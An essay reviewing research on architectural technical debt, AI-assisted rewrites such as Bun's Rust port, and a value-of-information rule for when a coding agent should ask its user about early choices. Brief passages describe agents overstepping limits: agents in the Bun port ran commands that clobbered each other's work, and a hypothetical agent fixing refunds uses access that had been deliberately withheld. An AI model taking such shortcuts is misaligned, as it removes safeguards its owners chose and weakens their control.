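The file that handled user accounts had links to 106 other files before the work and 35 afterwards. The number of flawed files, meaning those that use many others, are used by many others, and keep changing along with them, fell from 29 to 6. Propagation cost did not change because it is an average over the whole system, so an agent that wants to measure the debt a choice has created should look at the files around that choice.

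Brightsquid's managers said that the debt analysis mostly confirmed what the team already knew and that product plans determined what to restructure. The analysis gave them figures, which helped persuade the company to do the work all at once instead of piecemeal. The two engineers whom Cai and Sullivan described had no such figures, and their managers turned them down.

### Debt that spreads

New code can also build on a flaw and make it worse. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari describe this as contagious debt, a term Antonio Martini and Jan Bosch had already used in the title of a 2015 paper. The interest on such a debt grows along with the principal because more of the team's work involves the flawed part.

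An engineer at one of the companies that Ernst and colleagues studied said the original designers had planned a set of small components to check the database after each feature finished its work. Over the years, people forgot what the components were for and put all kinds of database code in them. Each person added a little to what was already there, without anyone deciding to abandon the design. An agent that uses existing code as its example could do the same much faster.

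The evidence for spreading debt comes mainly from what practitioners told researchers. *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (2021) describes one case study by Martini and colleagues with 25 participants in seven study units. Martini and Bosch also developed AnaConDebt, a method to help teams decide whether and when to repair a debt, and applied it to 12 systems at six companies. Architects had to identify the debts themselves before using the method, so it could not find a debt that everyone had overlooked.

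*A Case Study in Locating the Architectural Roots* reports that defective files in large systems usually have structural links to each other. At Brightsquid, about 295 files were involved in 80% of the bug fixes before the restructuring, and about as many were afterwards, even though the system had a thousand fewer files. Bugs may spread through the structural links, but the files may also share bugs because they all handle the same complicated task.

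Repairing architectural debt doesn't always reduce the number of dependencies. In their 2025 paper, Sutoyo and colleagues followed 18 cases in which parts that should have been independent had become entangled. After the repair, the number of classes (units of code) that depended on an affected class had risen by 57.5% on average, and the number it depended on had risen by 26.7%. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that repairs can make a design more complex. But the projects may also have grown in the meantime, and the later count could not include files that the repair deleted. An increase in dependents can also be harmless. A good storage interface has many, because its purpose is to give every endpoint one place to go.

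### Who repairs the debt, and when

The people who create architectural debt rarely repair it. In *The Dangers of Non-Self-Fixed Architecture Technical Debt*, Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026) traced 896 repaired debts in ten large Apache projects, including the database Cassandra and the search library Lucene. They used issue reports that two people had labelled by hand. For each report, they treated the last code change that mentioned it as the repair, then traced the repaired lines back to the change that had introduced most of them. They checked 45 cases by hand and confirmed all of the repairs and 42 of the introductions.

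The same person introduced and repaired the architectural debt in only 166 cases, or 18.5%. Earlier research by Tan and colleagues found that this share was about a third for code-level debt in Java projects and two thirds in Python projects. The figures are not fully comparable because Tan and colleagues used an automatic detector, but the low share for architectural debt is plausible. A programmer can tidy a function quickly, but an architectural repair often has to wait until someone has time for it, and by then the person who made the choice may have moved on.

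Debts also disappeared sooner when the people who introduced them did the repair. About 90% of these debts were gone within 1,000 days, while debts repaired by other people took more than 3,000 days to reach 90%. Within the first 30 days, introducers had repaired about 18% of the debts they would eventually repair, and other people had repaired about 6% of theirs. Repairs also came sooner if the person who made them was already active in the project when the debt arose. The median was 291 days, against 1,228 days if that person joined later.

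Newcomers may need time to reconstruct the reasons for a design, as Sutoyo and colleagues suggest, but part of the gap would exist even if knowledge made no difference. People leave projects, so the person who introduced a debt is more likely to have left after eight years than after a month. Someone who joins in the third year cannot repair a debt in the first. In both cases, the long wait determines who does the repair, rather than the reverse. Sutoyo and colleagues warn against reading their results as cause and effect, partly because difficult debts may both take longer and involve more people.

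The same problem affects their finding that debts lasted longer when related work had touched more files. The correlation was 0.61, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But they counted every file the related work touched between a debt's introduction and its repair, and that count grows the longer a debt lasts. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that widespread dependencies delay repair, though they may well do so.

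These times run from the day someone introduced the debt to the day someone repaired it. They include years when nobody worked on the problem, and they don't measure the hours spent on the repair. The study also leaves out unrepaired debts, which may include the ones that cause the most work.

#### When an agent introduced the debt

This paragraph is an inference from Sutoyo and colleagues' results, since they did not study agents. Many agents start a new task without memory of their reasoning in earlier ones. If a user asks such an agent to replace a database it chose a year ago, it can read the code but cannot recall why it rejected the alternatives. It therefore approaches the repair much as a newcomer would, even though it is the same product and perhaps the same model.

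If repairs are slow because of missing knowledge, most debts that agents create will be slow to repair from the first day. The user often never saw the choice, so they can't supply that knowledge. If people repair debts they introduced faster for a different reason, such as feeling responsible for their own code, an agent's lack of memory matters less. But an agent that has finished its task doesn't return to fix a shortcut unless asked, so the user has to know that the shortcut exists.

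Sutoyo and colleagues advise teams to write down the trade-off behind a debt, the parts it affects, and when and how they expect to repair it. An agent can do this in a few sentences while its reasons are still available. Nobody has measured how much time such notes save, but they take so little effort that even a small saving would justify them.

### Taking the first option

People often create architectural debt by accepting the first solution that seems good enough. For *The Influence of Cognitive Biases on Architectural Technical Debt*, Borowa, Zalewski and Kijas (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners, mostly software architects, about debts they had encountered. The researchers did not mention biases until the interviews were over. All three then searched the transcripts separately for 12 biases and discussed their differences until they agreed.

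They found 155 instances of bias across 70 debts. The most common was anchoring (24 instances), in which the first information people receive influences their judgement too much, so they prefer the first solution they thought of or heard about. The next most common were optimism bias (20), the unjustified belief that things will go better for oneself than for others, and confirmation bias (19), the habit of looking only for information that supports one's view.

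Ten of the debts were cases of architectural lock-in, where a component is so deeply embedded that replacing it would be extremely expensive or impossible. This kind of debt is the closest to a closed-off option. It usually began with a combination of anchoring and optimism. In one case, a maintenance team needed a system for tracking requests and adopted a simple open-source one they found online. They didn't consider that they might need to change it later, or that it was written in PHP, a language nobody on the team knew. When they needed new features, they could neither extend it easily nor get rid of it.

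Several biases in turn also led to lock-in. A manager heard that a technology was popular, met a salesman who described only its advantages, and bought it. The company then used it despite its faults because it had already paid for it. Agents that search the web for tools may find similarly one-sided information.

These interviews show how lock-in can happen but not how often a quick choice leads to it, because Borowa and colleagues asked only about debts. If 100 teams adopt the first tool they find and five regret it, interviews about debt will cover those five and leave out the other 95. The researchers also had to decide in hindsight whether a choice was biased. Taking the first adequate tool is sensible when replacing it would be easy, and it may later look like a mistake only because the project grew.

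Borowa and colleagues recommend collecting alternatives before deciding, asking other people to evaluate them, and routinely looking for the drawbacks of every idea. This advice comes from what participants suggested or had seen work, and the researchers did not test it in this study. It may apply to agents as well. The models that Twist and colleagues tested nearly always used SQLAlchemy for a database project, which also looks like choosing without considering alternatives, although the cause is probably different from human anchoring. A user who sees only the agent's first suggestion may anchor on it too.

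### Replacing a framework or a database

Most research on architectural debt measures how tangled a program is, and little of it covers the consequences of choosing the wrong technology. The closest large sample is 190 debts involving obsolete technology in a 2026 study by Sutoyo and colleagues. The people who introduced these debts repaired 17.4% of them, about the same share as for tangled structure. In the first month, they had made about 14% to 15% of their eventual repairs, while other people had made about 5% to 6% of theirs. This gap was smaller than for tangled structure and narrowed over time, possibly because moving to a new technology takes a while whoever does it.

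These figures don't separate databases from smaller components, and they don't include hours or costs. The study also counts from the day the code was written, though a library may have been an excellent choice then and become obsolete six years later. Old technology is not always debt, since an old database that still does everything its owner needs may cost nothing extra. Borowa and colleagues found that the people they interviewed often treated old technology and debt as the same thing.

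One respondent in the survey by Ernst and colleagues reported about four person-years of work to move a platform from a conventional processor with separate memory to a single chip, because its designers had not planned for the change. Another complained that keeping up with Microsoft's technology changes took significant effort and added no real value. One person interviewed by Borowa and colleagues had worked on a team that chose an open-source tool for a simple dashboard. As the team's needs grew, it changed so much of the code that it ended up maintaining its own version of the whole tool.

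Companies' own accounts have similar gaps. Airbnb and Asana replaced test tools, but tests hold no customer data and no outsider depends on them. OpenAI's estimate for splitting its main database covers work it has not done, and Buildkite's figures cover one column in a very large table. Companies also have more reason to write about a successful migration than an abandoned one, so published accounts may make replacement look easier than it usually is.

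If a user asks what it would cost to leave a framework in two years, the agent therefore has to estimate from the project itself, because this research doesn't provide a reliable average.

### How strong the evidence is for each kind of decision

None of these researchers could assign designs to teams. In a proper experiment, they would build the same service twice, once with database calls throughout the code and once with a storage interface, then give both versions to comparable teams with the same list of changes and record the hours. Difficult problems can produce both tangled code and slow work, so without such an experiment, some of the delay attributed to tangled code may come from the difficulty of the problem.

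The studies also start from debts that someone noticed, so they cannot show what share of early choices ever becomes a problem. That figure would be the most useful one to an agent deciding whether to interrupt the user. The studies rarely measure what a shortcut gained, either. A start-up that launched three months earlier because of a poor design may have made the right decision, even if it later spent 14 weeks on repairs.

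The table ranks five kinds of decision by the evidence that they cause lasting costs, from strongest to weakest.

| Decision | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How the parts depend on each other | Work records from one large firm, a before-and-after study, and 706 repaired debts | Hard problems may cause both the tangles and the extra work |
| Keeping an obsolete technology | 190 repaired debts | Calendar time only, with no hours or costs |
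| Choice of framework or platform | A large survey and a dozen interviews | Opinions and memories of things that went wrong |
| Choice of database | Accounts from individual companies | Mostly very large systems, and some figures are forecasts |
| Type of identifier | Individual incidents, such as the outage at Let's Encrypt | No comparison with projects that had no trouble |

The table does not rank decisions by cost. Researchers can extract dependencies from source code automatically, which makes structure easy to study. But a customer's script that relies on an ID number does not appear in that code, so identifiers could be the most expensive choice in the bookmark service and still come last in the table.

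## Whether AI rewriting makes early choices cheap to reverse

Almost every figure on architectural debt is based on repairs made by people. If agents can now make the same repairs in days, those figures overstate the effort needed to fix a poor early choice, and asking users to approve early choices may waste more time than it saves.

In the earlier example, a team had a 40% chance of picking the wrong database and lost 12 days on average by choosing at once. If an agent can replace the database in one day instead of 30, the average loss falls to 0.4 days, most of it the agent's time. Asking first always takes the user's time. They have to stop, read about two databases they may never have heard of, and decide when they know least about what the service will need. Agents are also improving, so a replacement that takes a week today may take an afternoon by the time anyone wants it. On this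 view, an agent should pick a sensible database, carry on, and replace it if it proves wrong.

Until recently, most programmers would have advised against rewriting software from scratch. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) quotes the programmer Joel Spolsky, who in 2000 called it "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make". The newsletter argues that agents have changed the economics of rewriting and lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X, Discord and elsewhere.

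### Two large rewrites

The fastest of these was at Bun, a program Anthropic bought that runs JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, but Sumner estimated in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to move it to Rust, with no time for fixes or new features. Until very recently, he wrote, the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun.

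Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others, which saw only the change, looked for reasons it was wrong. The agents then fixed compiler errors and failing tests until the whole test suite passed. They ported 535,496 lines in 11 days, which cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

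The 11 days ended when Sumner merged the code into the main version, but a stable release took much longer. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) found no new release as of 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge. It also noted that the $165,000 apparently left out the cost of the machines that ran the tests. Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, has since come out (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had been shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code since June, and Sumner wrote that barely anyone noticed. Sumner works for Anthropic and used one of its unreleased models, so he had reasons to present the project well, but the program is widely used and evidently works.

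GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, estimated that a whole team would previously have needed a year or two. According to Engineer's Codex, the work took about $120,000 in AI use and about three weeks of Toub's time. GitHub publicly credited one engineer and a team of agents, but Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that colleagues reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other languages.

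Sumner replaced everything at once, whereas Toub replaced one component at a time. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) counts 128 pull requests, and GitHub published 135 releases during the migration.

Bun's port cost about 31 cents per line of the old program. At that rate, moving a 10,000-line bookmark service to another language would cost about $3,100, and possibly much less, because one agent can read the whole program. So the objection holds for much code. If the service has good tests, changing its framework may now take hours instead of days or weeks.

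### What made the rewrites possible

In both projects, the agents had a working program to copy, so they could check what the old code did when they were unsure what the new code should do. Engineer's Codex warns that agents are most likely to miss the old system's hidden behaviour. In Bun, for example, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names the program could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests did not catch the mistake, but real projects hit the limit. The team has fixed this and the 18 other known regressions.

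The agents also had tests that still worked after the change. Bun's test suite, which has more than a million checks, is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig one. GitHub ran its existing end-to-end tests against the new code. A bookmark service may not have such tests. Tests that send requests to the service's web addresses will still work after a change of framework, but the agent has to rewrite any that call functions inside the old framework, so those no longer provide an independent check.

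Experienced engineers supervised the work too. Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. Early on, several agents ran commands that interfered with each other's unfinished changes, so he forbade those commands. When the agents produced bad code, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Toub is a Distinguished Engineer at Microsoft. Someone who accepted PostgreSQL without knowing there was an alternative could not supervise a project this way, though a small service needs less supervision.

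Bun's port also kept the program's structure. Sumner asked for Rust that looked like a direct translation of the Zig so that his team could still maintain it, and the agents copied even an old counting error. If forty endpoints in the bookmark service contain their own database calls, a port of this kind will keep those calls in all forty, just in another language. An agent can also restructure the code, using the same tests, but then someone has to decide what the better structure is, which can't be worked out from the old program.

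Anyone who puts off a rewrite also depends on the price and availability of a capable model later. When The Pragmatic Engineer first asked Sumner for details for *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the model he had used was unavailable because of US export controls.

### Code that agents keep extending

A port happens once, while an agent may add features to the same service every week. If each addition makes the code worse, later changes will take longer than the best rewrites suggest.

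*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, an agent receives a new requirement and must extend its earlier code without access to its previous conversation. The requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the structure. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for two more languages, and later three others. An agent that writes Python-specific code throughout the first version will have to redo much of it.

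None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. This standard is strict because one early mistake can fail every later stage. GPT 5.5 reached 28.1% when only the tests for the newest requirement counted. Newer models would probably do better. The average cost per stage more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem, though later stages may also have been harder.

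Orlanski and colleagues measured how far complexity had gathered in a few large functions, which they call structural erosion. They gave each function a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with more than 10 paths. Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, and eight with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 160 and the small ones weigh 20 each, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds the next feature to the large function, and it grows to 20 paths and 144 lines, its weight rises to 240 and erosion rises to 60%.

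Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and the agents' code was on average twice as eroded as code from 473 open-source Python projects. Asking for clean code improved the agents' initial code but did not slow its decline. Better models may not solve this by themselves, since average erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5 but rose slightly from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7.

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) found no such decline in the larger structure of real projects. The study compared 74 open-source Java projects that had started using agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of agent use, from six months before adoption to six months after. It counted architectural smells, which are recurring flaws in how parts of a program depend on each other, such as packages that depend on each other in a circle. Relative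 to the comparison group, the number of smells in the adopting projects changed by 1.1%, well within chance, while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. Smells per line therefore fell, but only because there was more code.

The two results can both be true because Orlanski and colleagues looked inside functions, while Larsen and Moghaddam looked at links between larger parts. Larsen and Moghaddam cite an earlier study by He and colleagues in which code complexity rose by 41% after 806 projects adopted the coding tool Cursor, so functions can get worse while the overall structure stays much the same. The Java projects were also about six years old on average and already had a structure for agents to follow. A user who starts a new project with an agent and never reads the code is in a situation closer to the benchmark's.

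Six months is also too short to rule out damage that builds up slowly. Nearly all the smells Larsen and Moghaddam counted were circular dependencies, so even a large increase in a rarer kind would barely change the total.

A third experiment raises doubts about whether erosion is a good measure of harm. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 add sixty business rules, one after another, to two versions of a small pet clinic application. In the version built with Spring, a common framework, each rule went into an existing piece of code, while in the version built with OfficeFloor, each rule became a separate function with a new connection to the others. The experiment ran each version ten times under each of five sets of instructions, for 6,000 changes in total.

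The two designs ended up with similar amounts of complexity but distributed it differently. Instructions about code quality changed the distribution in the Spring version but had little effect on the OfficeFloor version. An early choice of framework can therefore determine how much a user's later requests for tidier code achieve. The more concentrated code did better on cost, time and comprehension, although Orlanski and colleagues treat concentration as decay. This result is more credible because it goes against OfficeFloor's spread-out design, and Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor. The agent also implemented each rule correctly in over 99% of checks, so a long series of small changes to an established application does not have to end in failure.

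Structural decay in agent-written code is therefore a real risk for new projects, but nobody has shown how much harder it makes reversing an early choice. It may make little difference if the agent replaces the whole program and tests the new one by its behavior, but it matters more when the owner wants to change one part and keep the rest.

### Which reversal costs have fallen

Code is only one of the four kinds of reversal cost, and agents have affected the others much less.

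| Kind of cost | What agents have made faster | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Writing the replacement and fixing failed tests | Choosing a better structure and finding behaviour no test covers |
| Stored data | Writing the conversion and rehearsing it on a copy | Moving live records at a safe speed and checking them |
| Outside parties | Supporting an old interface beside a new one | Customers' updates, contracts and regulators' reviews |
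| People's knowledge | Explaining what the existing code does | Recovering unrecorded reasons and learning to run the new system |

Rehearsal improves the conversion of stored data. An agent can copy the database, run the conversion on the copy, compare every record and repeat until nothing differs. Many small teams would previously have skipped this because writing the checks took too long.

How much of people's knowledge of the code still applies after a rewrite depends on the kind of rewrite. Sumner says that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust, a benefit of keeping the structure. A redesign can remove an old mistake, but people then have to learn a new system, possibly one that nobody has read in full. Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new code.

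### A live service with customers

Suppose the bookmark service's owner decides after a year to switch databases and replace the counting numbers with UUIDs.

An agent could write the new storage code in an afternoon. It would then give every existing bookmark a UUID, copy the data to the new database while users continue to add bookmarks, and compare the two copies. For a few thousand users, the copying may take only minutes. The risk comes when the service switches to the new database. If the new code has a fault, the owner can return to the old code, but the old database won't contain bookmarks saved since the switch unless the service has kept writing to both.

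The interface takes longer to change. The service can keep a list that matches old numbers to UUIDs, so saved links continue to work. But the phone app and the customer's script expect whole numbers, so they will have trouble with new bookmarks that have only a UUID until other people update the app and the script. The service could keep issuing numbers for new bookmarks, but that would preserve the numbering the owner wanted to remove.

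In an invented but plausible example, reversing an early choice might take 20 days of coding by hand, 5 days to move and check the data, and 90 days' notice to customers, or 115 days in all. An agent that cuts the coding to one day reduces the total to 96 days, or by about 17%. For a service with no data and no customers, the same agent would cut the total from 20 days to one. Waiting out the notice period takes little effort, so the owner's work falls by a larger share than the total time, but the owner has to run both versions until the period ends.

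Downie faced similar requirements when he moved the blogging software DasBlog to a newer Microsoft framework, starting in 2017. Users' existing web addresses, feeds, settings and passwords had to keep working. Well-run services store passwords only in scrambled form, so a new program usually has to support the old scrambling method or ask everyone to choose a new password. Downie would have loved to have had agents for the project, but thinks he would still have needed to verify the old behaviour.

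The objection therefore applies to the framework and test tool but not to the identifiers. Whether it applies to the database depends on how much data the service stores and how much downtime its users will accept.

### Chad Fowler's argument

In *Most of Your Architecture Was Just Expensive Code* (The Phoenix Architecture, 2026), Chad Fowler (not Martin Fowler) argues that architecture matters more as code becomes easier to produce. He thinks programmers have long confused two reasons why a decision is hard to change. One is that much of the system's meaning depends on it, as with the choice of which service may alter the financial records. The other is only that rewriting the code takes so much work, an obstacle that agents are removing.

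He suggests telling them apart by imagining that an agent regenerates the whole system tomorrow, then asking whether you would care if a particular thing came out differently. You probably wouldn't care about a different web framework, but you would care if customer data could now leave a region it was supposed to stay in, or if a repeated request could charge someone twice.

Chad Fowler also thinks the old difficulty of changing software gave some protection. When a new permission system took six months, nobody changed it casually. An agent asked to fix a fault in refunds might find that the payment code can write directly to the financial records, and use that shortcut. The tests pass and the code looks simpler, but the payment code now has access that someone had deliberately withheld. Fowler recommends automatic checks that reject such changes, each with a recorded reason so that people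 can remove the check when the reason no longer applies.

The distinction is useful for the bookmark service, whose owner wouldn't care about a new test tool but would care if every saved link stopped working. The claim that architecture now matters more has less support. Chad Fowler relies mainly on reasoning and on reports such as one from Dex Horthy of HumanLayer, whose team tried to develop software without reading the code. After several serious failures, the team reportedly found it easier to rebuild parts by hand than to recover from what the agents had produced. Larsen and Moghaddam's results show no sign of such damage in established projects in the first six months.

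Written rules also need checking against the code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) examined 184 rules in agents' instruction files about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written. Commits made with agents broke rules more often than other commits (0.29% against 0.16%), but this comparison involved only 14 violations, so the difference could easily be chance.

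The regeneration test has two weaknesses for someone who didn't make the original choices. As Chad Fowler acknowledges, it works only for people who know what the system is supposed to guarantee, and a user who never saw the choice of identifier may not realise that customers' scripts depend on it. The test also covers only the finished system, not the work of getting there. The owner of the bookmark service may not care which database it uses, but a faulty move to a new one could still lose a year of bookmarks.

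## When a choice is worth the user's approval

A question about an early choice is worth asking the user if, on average, it saves more work than it takes. Agents have made a test tool easy to replace, so asking about that choice would pester the user. But a customer who has to update a script still needs as long as before to do it, and an agent that never asks will sometimes leave the user with weeks of work.

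Decision theorists call this saving the "value of information". Researchers who built on Arrow and Fisher's work found the same quantity in decisions about wild land. An agent can estimate it for a single technical choice from a few rough numbers.

### A rule in days of work

The agent needs five estimates:

- p is the chance that the user would prefer another option if they understood the alternatives.
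- s is the chance that the project lives long enough for the difference to matter.
- L is the loss, in days of work, if the mismatch comes to light late.
- q is the chance that the user's answer corrects a wrong choice.
- c is the cost of asking, also in days.

If the agent takes its default choice without asking, the expected loss is p·s·L. If it asks, the answer corrects a share q of the mismatches and leaves an expected loss of (1 − q)·p·s·L. Asking therefore saves q·p·s·L, and the agent should ask when

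q · p · s · L > c

All the figures that follow are invented. Asking the user one question takes 0.1 days, or 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. The figure is this high because the user has to read the question, perhaps look something up, decide, and then get back to other work, and the agent may sit idle in the meantime.

Suppose the agent is about to store the bookmarks in a PostgreSQL database hosted by an outside company. The user might prefer a database on their own server or a plain file, and switching after a year would take 15 days. The user is more likely to disagree with the agent's choice of test tool, but converting the tests would take only two hours.

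| | Storage | Test tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer corrects a wrong choice (q) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance that the user would prefer another option (p) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the project lives long enough (s) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss if found late (L) | 15 days | 0.25 days |
| Value of asking | 1.58 days | 0.04 days |
| Best response | Ask | Proceed |

The agent should ask about storage even if one of the estimates is far too high. The value of asking is almost 16 times the cost, so asking would still be worthwhile if the late move took one day instead of 15, or if the chance of a mismatch were 2% instead of 30%. If all four estimates were too high by the same factor, each would have to be about double the true value before the agent should stay silent.

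The margin is smaller for the test tool, where the value of asking would only have to be 2.3 times as large to justify a question. Still, correcting a single probability wouldn't be enough to justify one. Even if the user were certain to prefer another tool, asking would save 0.09 days and take 0.1. An error in L could change the answer, since the agent should ask if converting the tests took five hours instead of two. But even then, not asking would lose the user less than five minutes on average, because the two sides of the rule would be nearly equal.

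The estimates of p and s are not independent. A plain file may suit a bookmark service while it is small and fail only once it has thousands of users. So p should be the chance of a mismatch if the project survives, which can be well above the agent's first guess.

A question is also worthless if no answer would change the choice. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built planning problems in which a solver calculates how much each missing fact matters. In one about blending candy, learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, while learning the true price of maltose does. Similarly, an agent that would pick PostgreSQL for either a thousand bookmarks or a million has no reason to ask how many the user expects.

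### Agents that calculate the value of a question

Two research groups have had agents make this kind of calculation before each question. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it simulates the likely answers, revises the probabilities after each one, and works out how much the answers would improve its best action. It then subtracts a penalty for asking and asks the most valuable question. If no question's value exceeds the penalty, it acts without asking.

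Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, so the agent had a reason to ask more when the stakes were higher. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold that the researchers had to set by hand for each task.

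An agent can also learn by acting and letting the user correct the result. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) asks only if asking is better than acting now and perhaps being corrected. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, the agent asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall. In a set of cooking tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

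They also tested agents that asked questions to reduce their own uncertainty. With one model, these agents were about as accurate but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The bookmark service shows how this can happen. The agent is less sure of the user's view on the test tool (50%) than on storage (70%), so if it asked about its least certain guess first, it would start with the test tool.

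When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave ordinary reasoning models more reasoning effort, the models generally asked fewer questions. They appeared to use the extra effort to write a better answer instead of considering whether they needed to know more.

This research supports the form of the rule but can't provide figures for software. Both studies used AI models to simulate users, and both methods look only one question ahead. The simulated users in the question-answering test also saw each answer immediately and could correct it with a message. A user who doesn't know that the bookmarks have sequential ID numbers has no reason to object until a customer's script depends on them, so the agent can't count on an easy correction.

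### Ask, wait, carry on or build an interface

The agent has other ways to reduce the expected loss. It could postpone the choice, or take its default and leave a decision record, a short note of what it chose, what it rejected and why. It could also put the storage behind an interface, so replacing it takes less work.

Suppose the interface takes half a day to build and cuts the loss from 15 days to 4. Postponing the choice means building everything else on temporary storage, which also wastes half a day, and asking after the user has tried a prototype for a week. By then, a knowledgeable user would correct 80% of wrong choices instead of 70%, and a novice who has never chosen a database would correct 60% instead of 20%. The table gives the expected number of days lost with each response, including the time lost by asking.

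| Response | Knowledgeable user | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed and record | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Ask now | 0.78 | 1.90 |
| Defer, then ask | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| Add an interface without asking | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Add an interface and ask | 0.78 | 1.08 |

The first row is the expected loss, p·s·L, which is 0.3 × 0.5 × 15, or 2.25 days. Asking a knowledgeable user takes 0.1 days and leaves 30% of that loss, while asking a novice leaves 80%. The interface takes 0.5 days and reduces the expected loss to 0.3 × 0.5 × 4, or 0.6 days.

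The best response depends on the user, because the value of asking depends on the user's answer, whereas an interface works just as well for someone who knows nothing about databases. A user who has run web services may reply at once that the company doesn't allow outside hosting. A novice will probably spend 48 minutes on the question and then accept whatever the agent suggests. Asking alone is better than the interface alone if the answer would correct more than about 56% of wrong choices.

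Some users won't correct any of an agent's choices. Schipper answered every question from an agent by telling it to choose what it thought best, which makes q zero. An agent that gets this reply should stop asking about technology and spend the time making its choices easier to replace.

The rule also ignores the harm a novice's answer can do. If the agent asks a novice without adding an interface, and the novice talks it out of a good choice more than about one time in 15, asking does more harm than it prevents. Even knowledgeable people leave things out. In Tang and colleagues' study, after an agent had proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it. If users did the same with technical choices, q would be 0.57, and asking would be only slightly better than building the interface.

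By these estimates, once the agent has asked a knowledgeable user, adding an interface saves almost no time. For a novice who already has the interface, also asking a question saves about ten minutes on average, well within the estimates' margin of error.

Deferring looks mediocre in the table because the temporary storage wastes half a day. If the agent can build the rest of the service first without temporary storage, deferring loses 1.0 days with a novice and becomes the best response. Users who give up the project in the first week also never have to answer the question. An agent can't defer this way if it has nothing else to work on or needs real data to continue.

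The agent should include a decision record with each of these responses, which takes a few minutes. The record alone doesn't reduce the expected loss of 2.25 days unless the user reads it while the choice is still easy to change. For the test tool, a record is enough, because proceeding has an expected loss of 0.06 days and asking takes 0.12 days.

An interface inside the program can't protect every choice. If customers have saved ID numbers in their own scripts, changing those IDs can still break the scripts, so the agent has to ask about ID numbers early or avoid exposing them. The agent doesn't need to ask if it does what Buildkite does, which is to use sequential numbers inside the system and give customers UUIDs.

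### Losses that an average hides

Under the rule, a 1% chance of losing 100 days counts the same as a certain loss of one day. That is reasonable for ordinary rework, since a user who makes many such choices will gain on some and lose on others. The rule works badly for losses that the user could not recover from or has no right to accept.

Bookmarks can reveal an illness or a political view, so an agent should not save time by leaving the database open to anyone who finds its address. The estimate could favour leaving it open if the prototype will probably be gone in a month, but the chance of survival should not count here, because this is what Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call toxic debt. The agent should close the database without asking the user for permission to leave it open, because the people whose bookmarks are in it would not be the ones answering.

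An agent should ask about legal duties and contracts even when the estimate would not otherwise justify a question. The user may have promised a customer that data will stay in one country, and the project's files may not mention it. If the agent is about to send personal data to a new company or country, it should tell the user where the data would go and ask whether any duty or promise forbids it. The agent needs this information because the user's approval would not cancel an obligation to someone else.

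An agent can easily overlook the time its choices take from people other than the owner. Suppose it changes the service's response format. Correcting that later would take the owner half a day, and each of forty customers would need half a day to adapt. With the probabilities from the storage example, asking saves only 0.05 days if the agent counts just the owner's work, so it would proceed without asking. Including the customers raises the loss to 20.5 days and the value of asking to 2.15 days. The agent should count the customers' time and mention it in the question, since the owner may overlook it too.

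### Whether an agent can make the estimates

One fair objection is that an agent doesn't know p or L, because p depends on a user it has just met and L depends on future events. Some evidence supports this. In Tang and colleagues' tests, four leading models uncovered only a slightly larger share of the facts that changed the best plan than of similar facts that made no difference. The models that Twist and colleagues studied often used a programming language they would not have recommended, so a model's stated confidence in its own choice is a poor guide to p.

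Repeating the request doesn't help much either, because getting the same tool every time shows only how strong the model's habit is, and the user may still prefer a different tool.

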